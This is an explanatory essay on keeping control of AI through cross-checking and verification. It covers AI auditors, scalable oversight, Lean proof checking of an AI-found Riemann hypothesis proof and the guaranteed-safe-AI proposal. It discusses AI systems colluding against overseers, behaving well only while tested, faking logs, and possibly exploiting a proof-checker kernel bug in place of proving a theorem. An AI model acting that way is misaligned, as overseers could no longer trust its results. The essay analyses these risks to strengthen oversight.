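# Keeping control of AI through cross-checking and verification

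## What it means to check a system that knows more than its checkers

In AI safety, verification means establishing that a specific claim about an AI system or its output is true, without relying on trust in whoever made the claim. Cross-checking means having two or more checkers examine the same work and comparing their verdicts. Some proposals for controlling very capable AI rely on both. People would test what the systems produce, have independent systems and reviewers examine the same work, and act only on what passes. This approach is attractive because nobody has to be as clever as the system being checked, and AI systems already outperform most people at many tasks.

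In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the idea of having AI systems check each other "AI checks and balances". He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some are flatterers and some want to steal the money, and the child cannot tell them apart by interviewing them. But the child could make the applicants assess each other. If one of them can point to the page in the accounts where a rival's figure is wrong, the child only has to look at that page.

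One AI system would write a plan and others would search it for flaws, or audit the first system's behaviour at random. Karnofsky emphasises giving the auditors a different incentive. Training might reward the audited system for any answer that people rate highly, and reward the auditor for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. A system trained only to find and patch security holes has little to gain from failing to report one, and even less if rival systems are likely to report it.

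The judge is the person or weaker model whose verdict decides whether people accept an output, and the capability gap is how far the checked system exceeds the judge at the task. The strongest form of the proposal is that a judge can cope with a large capability gap if other systems can break the work into points small enough for the judge to settle, and if people really do refuse what fails. Karnofsky names two ways this could go wrong. The AI systems might coordinate against people, or their arguments might become too hard for a person to assess. He thinks a varied set of checkers would make coordination harder, but he leaves both problems open. He also has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent.

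### The case that nobody can verify advanced AI

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), by the University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that more checking makes a proof more likely to be right but never certain. Whoever checks the proof may make a mistake, so someone has to check the checker, and someone else has to check that person. The chain eventually ends, typically at a single human being whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Yampolskiy extends the argument to software and then to AI, and conjectures that the more generally intelligent a system is, the less anyone can predict, control or verify it.

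The regress argument on its own is weaker than it sounds, because it applies equally to adding up a restaurant bill. Yampolskiy concedes in the same paper that probabilistic methods should give as much assurance as people are willing to spend resources on, and he notes that his own argument is unverifiable too. A judge does not need certainty if the error rate is low enough for the stakes.

His recent version is harder to answer. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared a program that schedules flights with a system capable of new physics. A tester can list the ways a flight booking can go wrong, such as a departure after the traveller has to arrive, and test for each. Nobody can list the ways an invention can go wrong before anyone has thought of it. He also sets a very high bar, a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however capable the system becomes and whoever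 attacks it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into their premises, traces this bar to his view that an existential failure allows no second chance. Guaranteeing safety would then mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

The argument assumes that there is no list of failures and no second chance. How much of the list is actually missing depends on the task.

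### Factoring: hard to do, easy to check

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. RSA encryption relies on this being hard for very large numbers. According to Scientific American, the company that RSA's inventors founded published a list of numbers in 1991, each the product of large secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them.

One of these numbers, RSA-896, is 896 bits (270 decimal digits) long. Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored it with the company's model Claude on 19 September 2026 and posted the two factors in *RSA-896* (2026). He had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to an average of roughly 1,100 chips running at once.

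Checking the answer takes one multiplication of two 135-digit factors. The method taught in school needs 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, plus many additions. A laptop does this in far less than a second, and a patient person could do it in a few days. Anyone can check the first and last few digits quickly by hand. The factors end in 7919 and 3489, and 7,919 × 3,489 = 27,629,391, so the product must end in 9391, as RSA-896 does. The factors begin with 6366 and 6472, and 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20, which matches the 4120 at the start of RSA-896.

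A forger could pass a back-of-the-envelope check by choosing numbers with suitable first and last digits, but multiplying the numbers in full exposes any wrong pair because the product is different. Computer scientists call a checker like this sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim.

The correctness of a factorization does not depend on the honesty of the person who found it. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-896 was the second factoring record in 16 days. Eric Lu set the earlier record with RSA-260, and his factors were correct even though he at first gave almost no account of the method. Scientific American had only a remark, perhaps a joke, about "good old paper and pencil".

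Factoring belongs to a large class of problems, called NP, in which a "yes" answer comes with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Machine-checked proof is similar in that finding the proof may take years, but a small program can check the finished steps one at a time. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. People infer it from decades of failure to find a fast method, and the 2048-bit version is still out of reach. A theoretical cryptography result that Anthropic reported in November 2026 did not change this. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, cites the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai's view that the result will not threaten today's encryption. A fast factoring method would weaken encryption but would hardly matter for oversight, because multiplying the factors would still be just as good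 a check.

### Work with no short check

A lot of useful work can be checked piece by piece, even when no single check can settle whether all of it is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organizer who receives a schedule from a language model, along with the claim that it contains no conflicts. The organizer picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker's availability, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule must meet J requirements and breaks at least one, this check exposes a violation with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model writes in its defence. Each passed check adds evidence for the schedule, and the organizer accepts it once the evidence crosses a threshold set beforehand.

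Suppose the schedule breaks ten of its 200 requirements. Then 59 random checks will catch a conflict with 95 percent probability. If the schedule breaks only one, the same confidence takes 598 random checks, and the organizer would do better to go through all 200 in order. Spot checks are good at finding common faults, but they can easily miss a rare one, even if it would be disastrous.

Human checkers also make mistakes. If the organizer wrongly reports a conflict in one check out of a hundred, and one failed check means rejection, a flawless schedule passes all 59 checks only about 55 percent of the time. Extra checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim but increase the chance of rejecting a true one, and Zhang and colleagues prove general bounds on both kinds of error.

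Their method needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and a known limit on how often a check lets a false claim through. Much of what people would want from a very capable system meets neither condition. For example, a reviewer of a thirty-year plan for a country's electricity supply can confirm the sums and today's prices, but whether the plan is good depends on events over the next thirty years. By the time the reviewer could know, it would be too late to reject the plan.

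Policy advice has the further problem that a country that follows it never observes what would have happened otherwise. It may therefore be impossible to score the advice even in hindsight, and citizens disagree about what would count as a good score. Safety arguments may be the hardest to check, because they have to show that an AI system will not cause serious harm in situations that have not arisen yet. Clean tests cannot establish this, however many there are, because a single counterexample would refute it.

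Even where a correct answer exists, checking it can take more work than anyone will do. Yaniv Romano, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, says in the university's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) that a model can produce in seconds a result that takes people months or years to confirm. He calls this the "verification burden". In the Into the Impossible episode *Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy gives the example of a proof a billion pages long, which no human could verify in practice. A computer might be able to check such a proof if it were written in a formal language. It could not check the electricity plan this way, because nobody knows how to write the specification, the precise statement of what a good plan has to satisfy.

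### An output, a system, and the power to decide

People use "verification" to mean three different things. They may mean checking one output, such as the factors of RSA-896. They may mean checking a property of a whole system, for example that Claude will never use a password nobody gave it, on any task or under any instructions. Or they may mean that people keep the power to choose what the systems work on, turn down a proposal, and replace a system they no longer want.

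Weis's multiplication settles whether the factors are right, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Claude's conduct on any other task. Testers see only a sample of a system's behaviour. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares them to cycling's drug testers, who saw Lance Armstrong as unusually clean because his doping was so well concealed. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy's wider case against control, quotes David Jilk's conclusion that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent conforms absolutely to a given set of rules. This rules out a single method that works for every conceivable agent, but not a proof about a particular system that engineers designed with that proof in mind.

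People can check an AI system's work and still lose the power to decide. Suppose a national railway hands its timetabling to an AI system. An independent program checks every train in each timetable against every other, and in fifteen years it never passes a timetable with a conflict. Over those years the human planners retire, the railway hires no new ones, and the timetables get tighter, until nobody on the staff could draw one up. Thousands of conflict-free timetables are possible each season, and the system picks the one that goes forward, so it also picks which towns lose their early train. The minister has the legal right to reject that timetable, but then no trains would run on Monday.

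Every output in this story is correct and the checks are as good as they can be, but the railway has still lost control of the decision. To keep control, it would have needed working planners, a fallback timetable and someone with the authority to use it, and checking timetables provides none of these. Cold Takes describes a related difficulty, which it calls the King Lear problem. How a system behaves while people hold power over it is poor evidence of how it will behave once they have given that power away.

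### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the research field that studies how weak judges can supervise strong systems. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where the problem was a shortage of human attention. Checking whether a system has truly done well may take too much of that attention to do often, so training has to rely on limited checks. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. More reviewers or longer hours would ease the 2016 problem but would do little for the 2022 one, because the reviewers lack the ability to judge the work.

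Experiments on this kind of checking are hard to score, because if the judge cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, the experimenter may not be able to either. Cotra's way around this, "sandwiching", is to pick a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. Only at the end do experts mark the result, supplying the ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of the judge.

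Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial with answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialized exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story with a five-minute limit. They beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with four people on each task and 100 questions. The researchers also excluded a fifth person from each group who had outscored the model unaided and so was not a weaker judge. The results are decent evidence that people can get good answers from a flawed system that knows somewhat more than they do, on questions with known answers.

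Later researchers tried more elaborate protocols, including debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

### When the models and their checkers both change

The checking has to succeed repeatedly over decades, on systems that keep changing. Karnofsky worries that checks and balances will work well at first, developers will keep building more capable systems, and at some point the old methods will stop working without anyone noticing. Yampolskiy's ideal is for every generation of a self-improving system to produce a proof of its safety that outsiders can examine.

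Suppose that each new generation of models has a 1 percent chance of carrying a serious fault past its checkers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fault gets through is 33 percent over 40 generations and 63 percent over 100. Yampolskiy concludes that the chance must be zero every time, which nobody can achieve. But if the chance started at 1 percent and halved with each generation, the total would stay below 2 percent however many generations followed. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether help from AI improves the checking faster than growing capability makes it harder. Yampolskiy's trade-off between capability and control in effect assumes that checking will fall behind and the chance of a missed fault will rise.

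The people who check AI systems change too, though more slowly. Most of those who can judge an AI-written proof or program today learned by writing their own, which their successors may never have had to do. Some checks will survive this turnover. A schoolchild in 2126 will be able to confirm the factors of RSA-896 by long multiplication, without having heard of Claude or Weis. But a judgment from 2026 that a model was safe to release will be no help by then, because the model will be long out of use and the people who understood its test results will be dead. Whoever has to judge the model of 2126 will rely on whatever skills their teachers thought worth passing on.

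## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checking 17 million lines that no person has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof came without a paper and consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code, which nobody had read from beginning to end. Specialists certified that it was correct a day later, which they could do because of the software Alpöge and Claude had written it in.

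### How Lean checks a proof

That software, Lean, is a proof assistant. Users write every step of a proof in a language that a computer can check. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013 and that it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can cite.

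A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Here is a very small one:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = k + k

theorem ten_is_even : IsEven 10 := ⟨5, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The second line names and states the theorem that 10 is even, and the proof follows the last `:=`. The proof consists of the number 5 and the word `rfl`, an instruction to work out both sides of 10 = 5 + 5 and confirm that they agree. Lean would reject the proof if it used 4 instead of 5, because 4 + 4 is 8.

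A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, ultimately accepts or rejects each proof. Most of the rest of Lean helps people write proofs. Serious proofs are much longer than this one, but they also break down into small steps, and the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether the author understood it. Multiplying the factors of RSA-896 worked as a check for the same reason.

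People do have to trust that the kernel is sound, and they have to trust the statement and the definitions it uses. Suppose the little file had defined "even" with n = k instead of n = k + k. Every number would then count as even, and the kernel would accept a proof that 7 is even. No kernel, however sound, can detect this mistake, because what people mean by "even" is nowhere in the file.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a subtler example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He writes what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement if the kernel is sound. A slip that makes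 a statement easier to prove than its author intended is worse, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

### The false disproof of July 2026

The kernel itself failed four months before Alpöge's release, in a case concerning the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception in nearly a century.

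On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The file contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for steps that an author has yet to fill in. It passed checks by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language, Rust.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. These are data types that contain themselves inside some other container, like a family tree in which each person comes with a list of smaller family trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. If the original type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the kernel left it out of the auxiliary type and never checked what the author had put there. An author could put nonsense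 there and use it to prove `False`, which is Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

Nanoda did check that spot, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying the name of a type in a certain kind of expression. Kumar's file contained exactly the kind of nonsense that nanoda missed. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug and a fix was already out, but the disproof passed a week-old version of nanoda.

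One file got past both kernels through two unrelated flaws, which looks like a remarkable accident. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested AI models had become strong enough to find the kernel bug. Either way, the usual arithmetic for two checkers is too optimistic. If each kernel wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, independently and at random, only one in a million would get past both. But a capable system looking for a way past both does not pick proofs at random, and it needs to find only one that works.

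On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. Some people also wanted to restrict the feature that had made the disproof possible, which lets authors write programs that send declarations straight to the kernel, bypassing the front end that would have caught the bad input. De Moura thought this was misguided. An attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

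### Whether a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist, took the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* as evidence against a practice common in the field, which is to keep a complete record of each proof so that other programs can check it again. Lean does this, and the records use a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the towing has broken the first car and the spare doesn't work either.

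That last part of the joke is a technical claim. In his view, the systems that keep such records also build the most into their kernels, including nested inductive types, and a bigger kernel has more places for bugs. In older systems such as HOL Light, the kernel contains only a few rules. Users must derive everything else from them, which is laborious, but a mistake in the derived part cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson does not claim that this makes a system infallible, and points out that Isabelle, the proof assistant he works with, has had soundness bugs too.

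De Moura defended independent checking two days later. He said that it had taken two different bugs in two programs to get the Collatz file through, and that people who relied on nanoda needed to keep it up to date. He also cited new evidence from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had searched the official kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught.

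De Moura has the stronger argument about the value of independent checkers, because a second checker would have caught the problem in each of these cases. Paulson could reply that people went looking for these bugs and that nobody had published a false theorem with them, but a second checker is meant to stop whatever gets past the first. De Moura also reports that a third kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because Carneiro had ported that part of the code. An extra checker is less useful if it shares an origin with the others, because their errors can be correlated. The same worry applies to language models.

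None of this weakens Paulson's argument for small kernels, and Lean's developers have moved some way towards his view. One of them, Arthur Adjedj, has been renovating the official kernel and working on simpler ones.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

More bugs turned up in August, along with a new worry that an AI agent given a very hard proof to deliver might find it easier to exploit a bug in the kernel than to prove the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has yet to see an agent try this without being told to. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI almost certainly could exploit such a bug, and that fixing the flaws is urgent.

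Breitner wanted a kernel that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. On 30 July he explained a first version of the idea to Claude. The checker would justify every step inside a simpler logical system, based on set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up. Its successor, con-leche, has a single proof that covers the whole program, so it does not have to justify each step.

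*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, every Lean expression can be read as a set so that all the accepted theorems are true. `False` cannot be true under such a reading, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

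Two assumptions remain. One is that the set theory behind the model is free of contradictions. Nobody can fully remove this kind of assumption, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The other is that the compiled program does what con-leche's source code specifies. To reduce the risk of a compiler bug, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a verification tool, Aeneas, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, and the two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

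By 15 October 2026, Lean users could check a proof with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron by running one command, `lake check --paranoid`. Alpöge released his proof five weeks later.

### What Alpöge released

The zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2.

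This matters because the zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. As Aaronson explains it, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n is close to what it would be if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, with an error not much larger than the square root of n. Up to a million, those probabilities add up to about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. The difference is about 130, well below 1,000, the square root of a million. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays on that scale however far anyone counts.

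Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the note and the accompanying code, which has 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no explanatory comments. The code also proves the analogous statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to apply to the integers a method that had worked for curves over finite fields. He admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish.

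This would come close to disqualifying an ordinary paper. Referees rely on an author who can answer questions, and they would be wary of a company announcing a historic result a day after its stock-market debut, as happened here. (Alpöge says the cynical reading of the timing is false.) The astrophysicist Angela Collier joked about it on social media, posing as someone who can neither check nor understand the proof and who tells everyone else that they can't check it either. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) argues that the joke fails because people can check the proof. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by understanding them, but the purpose of a formal system like Lean is to let people check a proof without understanding it.

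### Buzzard's four tests

Eight days before the release, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean code written by AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them: whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, whether the code compiles, whether it actually proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in the kernel. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the day after the release, certified that the proof passes all four checks.

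The statement was easy to check because Alpöge had used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Since n starts at 0, this correctly excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes 1 because a Lean function needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign the zeta function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

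Some theorems are harder to state. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, which is an uncomfortable position to be in. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

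Compiling a proof of this size takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but he ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of its release (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of other people soon reported the same result.

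A file that compiles may still prove something other than the theorem in its title. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine the zeta function as something simpler, or add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, which Lean would accept without proof. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proving them. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the one stated in the challenge file. Sutherland found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the 8,322 Mathlib files used matched the official ones byte for byte.

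The remaining risk was a repeat of the Collatz problem, in which a proof passes only because the kernel has a bug. The checkers worked from an export, a data file of about 62 GB that contains the full proof and cannot run code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with them. The official kernel and lean4lean also checked the compiled files one by one.

| Kernel | Who wrote it | Result |
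|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | Lean's developers | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | AI translation of con-leche, with a proof that it matches | Accepted the export |

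The checks ran less smoothly than the table suggests. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one data type in the proof and returned no verdict, so he used a newer version of con-leche. The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier found that this check, which is slow because it uses a single thread, was still running on the morning of 22 November.

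A much shorter proof soon made that loose end unimportant. Volunteers had tried to trim the original by deleting code that the final theorem never used, but they could remove only about 8 percent, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the rewrite's theorems are identical to Alpöge's and that every kernel accepted it in a five-hour run on 26 November.

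The rewrite also made the proof practical for more people to check. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the short version builds in one to two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory.

### Claude on both sides of the check

Claude helped to find the proof, so it seems odd to rely on Claude to check it. Yet Claude also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that approved the proof, and the argument that con-leche can be trusted. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

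The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so nobody has to take Claude's word for it. To get a faulty con-leche past Breitner, Claude would have had to get the theorem about con-leche misstated, which people can look for by reading the statement, or exploit an unknown bug in the official kernel.

If there was such a bug and Claude exploited it, con-leche might accept false proofs despite its certificate that it never does. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still have had to get past nanoda, which Bailey wrote separately and which had caught all the kernel bugs that Selsam found. Nanoda follows the same logical theory as the official kernel, so a contradiction in that theory would affect both. Con-leche's proof rules out such a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent, so together con-leche and nanoda cover both programming errors and flaws in the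 logic.

An agent such as Claude Code could in principle invent a log file, but it could hardly make dozens of people produce the same 62 GB export on their own machines. Sutherland has published the file, a digital fingerprint that reveals any alteration, and the few commands anyone needs to repeat the check by hand. He told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was approximately zero, which seems about right given this much redundancy.

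### When the Lean code proves something else

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how much depends on the tests that don't involve the kernel. The company published 722 mathematics papers at once, and its models had worked on each for an average of three hours. About 45 percent came with Lean code. The company has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

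A paper can come with Lean code and still have an unchecked main theorem. According to Xena, OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 theorems, but in around 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper instead of the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result in itself.

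OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. He has no particular reason to think the remaining tests would fail, but when he wrote, nobody had yet run them systematically. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent. That check is useful, but a consistent proof of the wrong theorem, such as Corollary 5.4, would pass it. Somebody has to compare the code with the paper to notice the mismatch.

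Even when the theorem is right, the Lean proof may not correspond to the written proof. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The machine check then provides no assurance about the text that people read, and an error there could survive and mislead whoever builds on it. Alpöge's release could not have this problem because there was no written proof.

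Even so, the record of Lean-checked results is good. When Aaronson bet on 20 November that the Riemann proof would stand, he noted that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction so far, while several without them had. Mathematics has a large stock of definitions that people already agree on. Most other fields lack this, so anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is safe will first have to write down what "safe" means.

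### True, and nobody knows why

Some mathematicians and philosophers were unhappy with the result for reasons unrelated to errors. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. A mathematician can, in principle, go through an ordinary proof herself, so she doesn't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. The proof also passes on the ideas that make the theorem true, which other people can then use. On this view, 17 million lines of Lean give mathematicians neither their own reasons to believe the theorem nor ideas they can use.

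A week before the release, Benjamin Friedman made a similar point about trust in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but thinks this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

This is partly right, but running a checker on one's own computer is much better than taking someone's word. The user has to trust a few programs that thousands of people have tested and that experts are trying to break. Ordinary mathematics also only loosely fits the ideal of checking everything oneself. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians constantly rely on each other outside their own specialities, and that published proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes.

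On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. People could read this one, and an expert, Brian Conrad, had been doing so for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him with problems they had found in the argument with the help of AI models. Being able to read a proof gives people a chance to find its errors but doesn't guarantee that they will.

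Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, had stated the opposite view in October, before there was a Riemann proof. He values mathematics for being consistent, and reliable enough for science and civilization to depend on. His own project took about 20 person-years to reach that standard. By the same standard, Alpöge's proof is a real triumph. Thousands of published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer rest on an unproven assumption, whether or not anybody can follow the proof.

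Aaronson agrees with Hales that the certificate counts and with the critics that it is not enough. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), an earlier piece about the OpenAI papers, he gave a practical reason to make the effort, which is that people who understood the new ideas could use them for all sorts of other things.

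This position is hard to fault. Buzzard assumed the theorem was true when he remarked, in a line McBurnett quotes, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The theorem is proved, even though we lack an explanation of why it holds.

When people supervise AI systems this way, the missing understanding matters most in the first of Buzzard's tests. People could vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because generations of number theorists had worked with the zeta function and knew how it should be defined. The next important theorem may involve objects that only an AI system has worked with. Somebody will have to judge whether those objects are defined the right way, and a person who knows only that the proofs were accepted, without understanding them, will be poorly equipped to do so.

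Mathematicians have started trying to understand the proof. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. The unfinished guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims in classical language, which it does not yet prove. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

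## Proving that an AI system is safe: the guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer of a dangerous AI system should have to supply a proof that the system is safe, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does harm. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

The paper argues that testing alone cannot provide this assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. The paper compares the problem with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

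Under the proposal, a guaranteed safe system has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model predicts.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would give. Specifications run from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, with improvised tests at level 1 and a proof short enough for a person to read at level 10. The authors want a verifier of at least level 8, where the developer can calculate how much remains unchecked. They don't insist on readable proofs, because people can instead read the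 code of the proof checker, which can be only a few hundred lines long.

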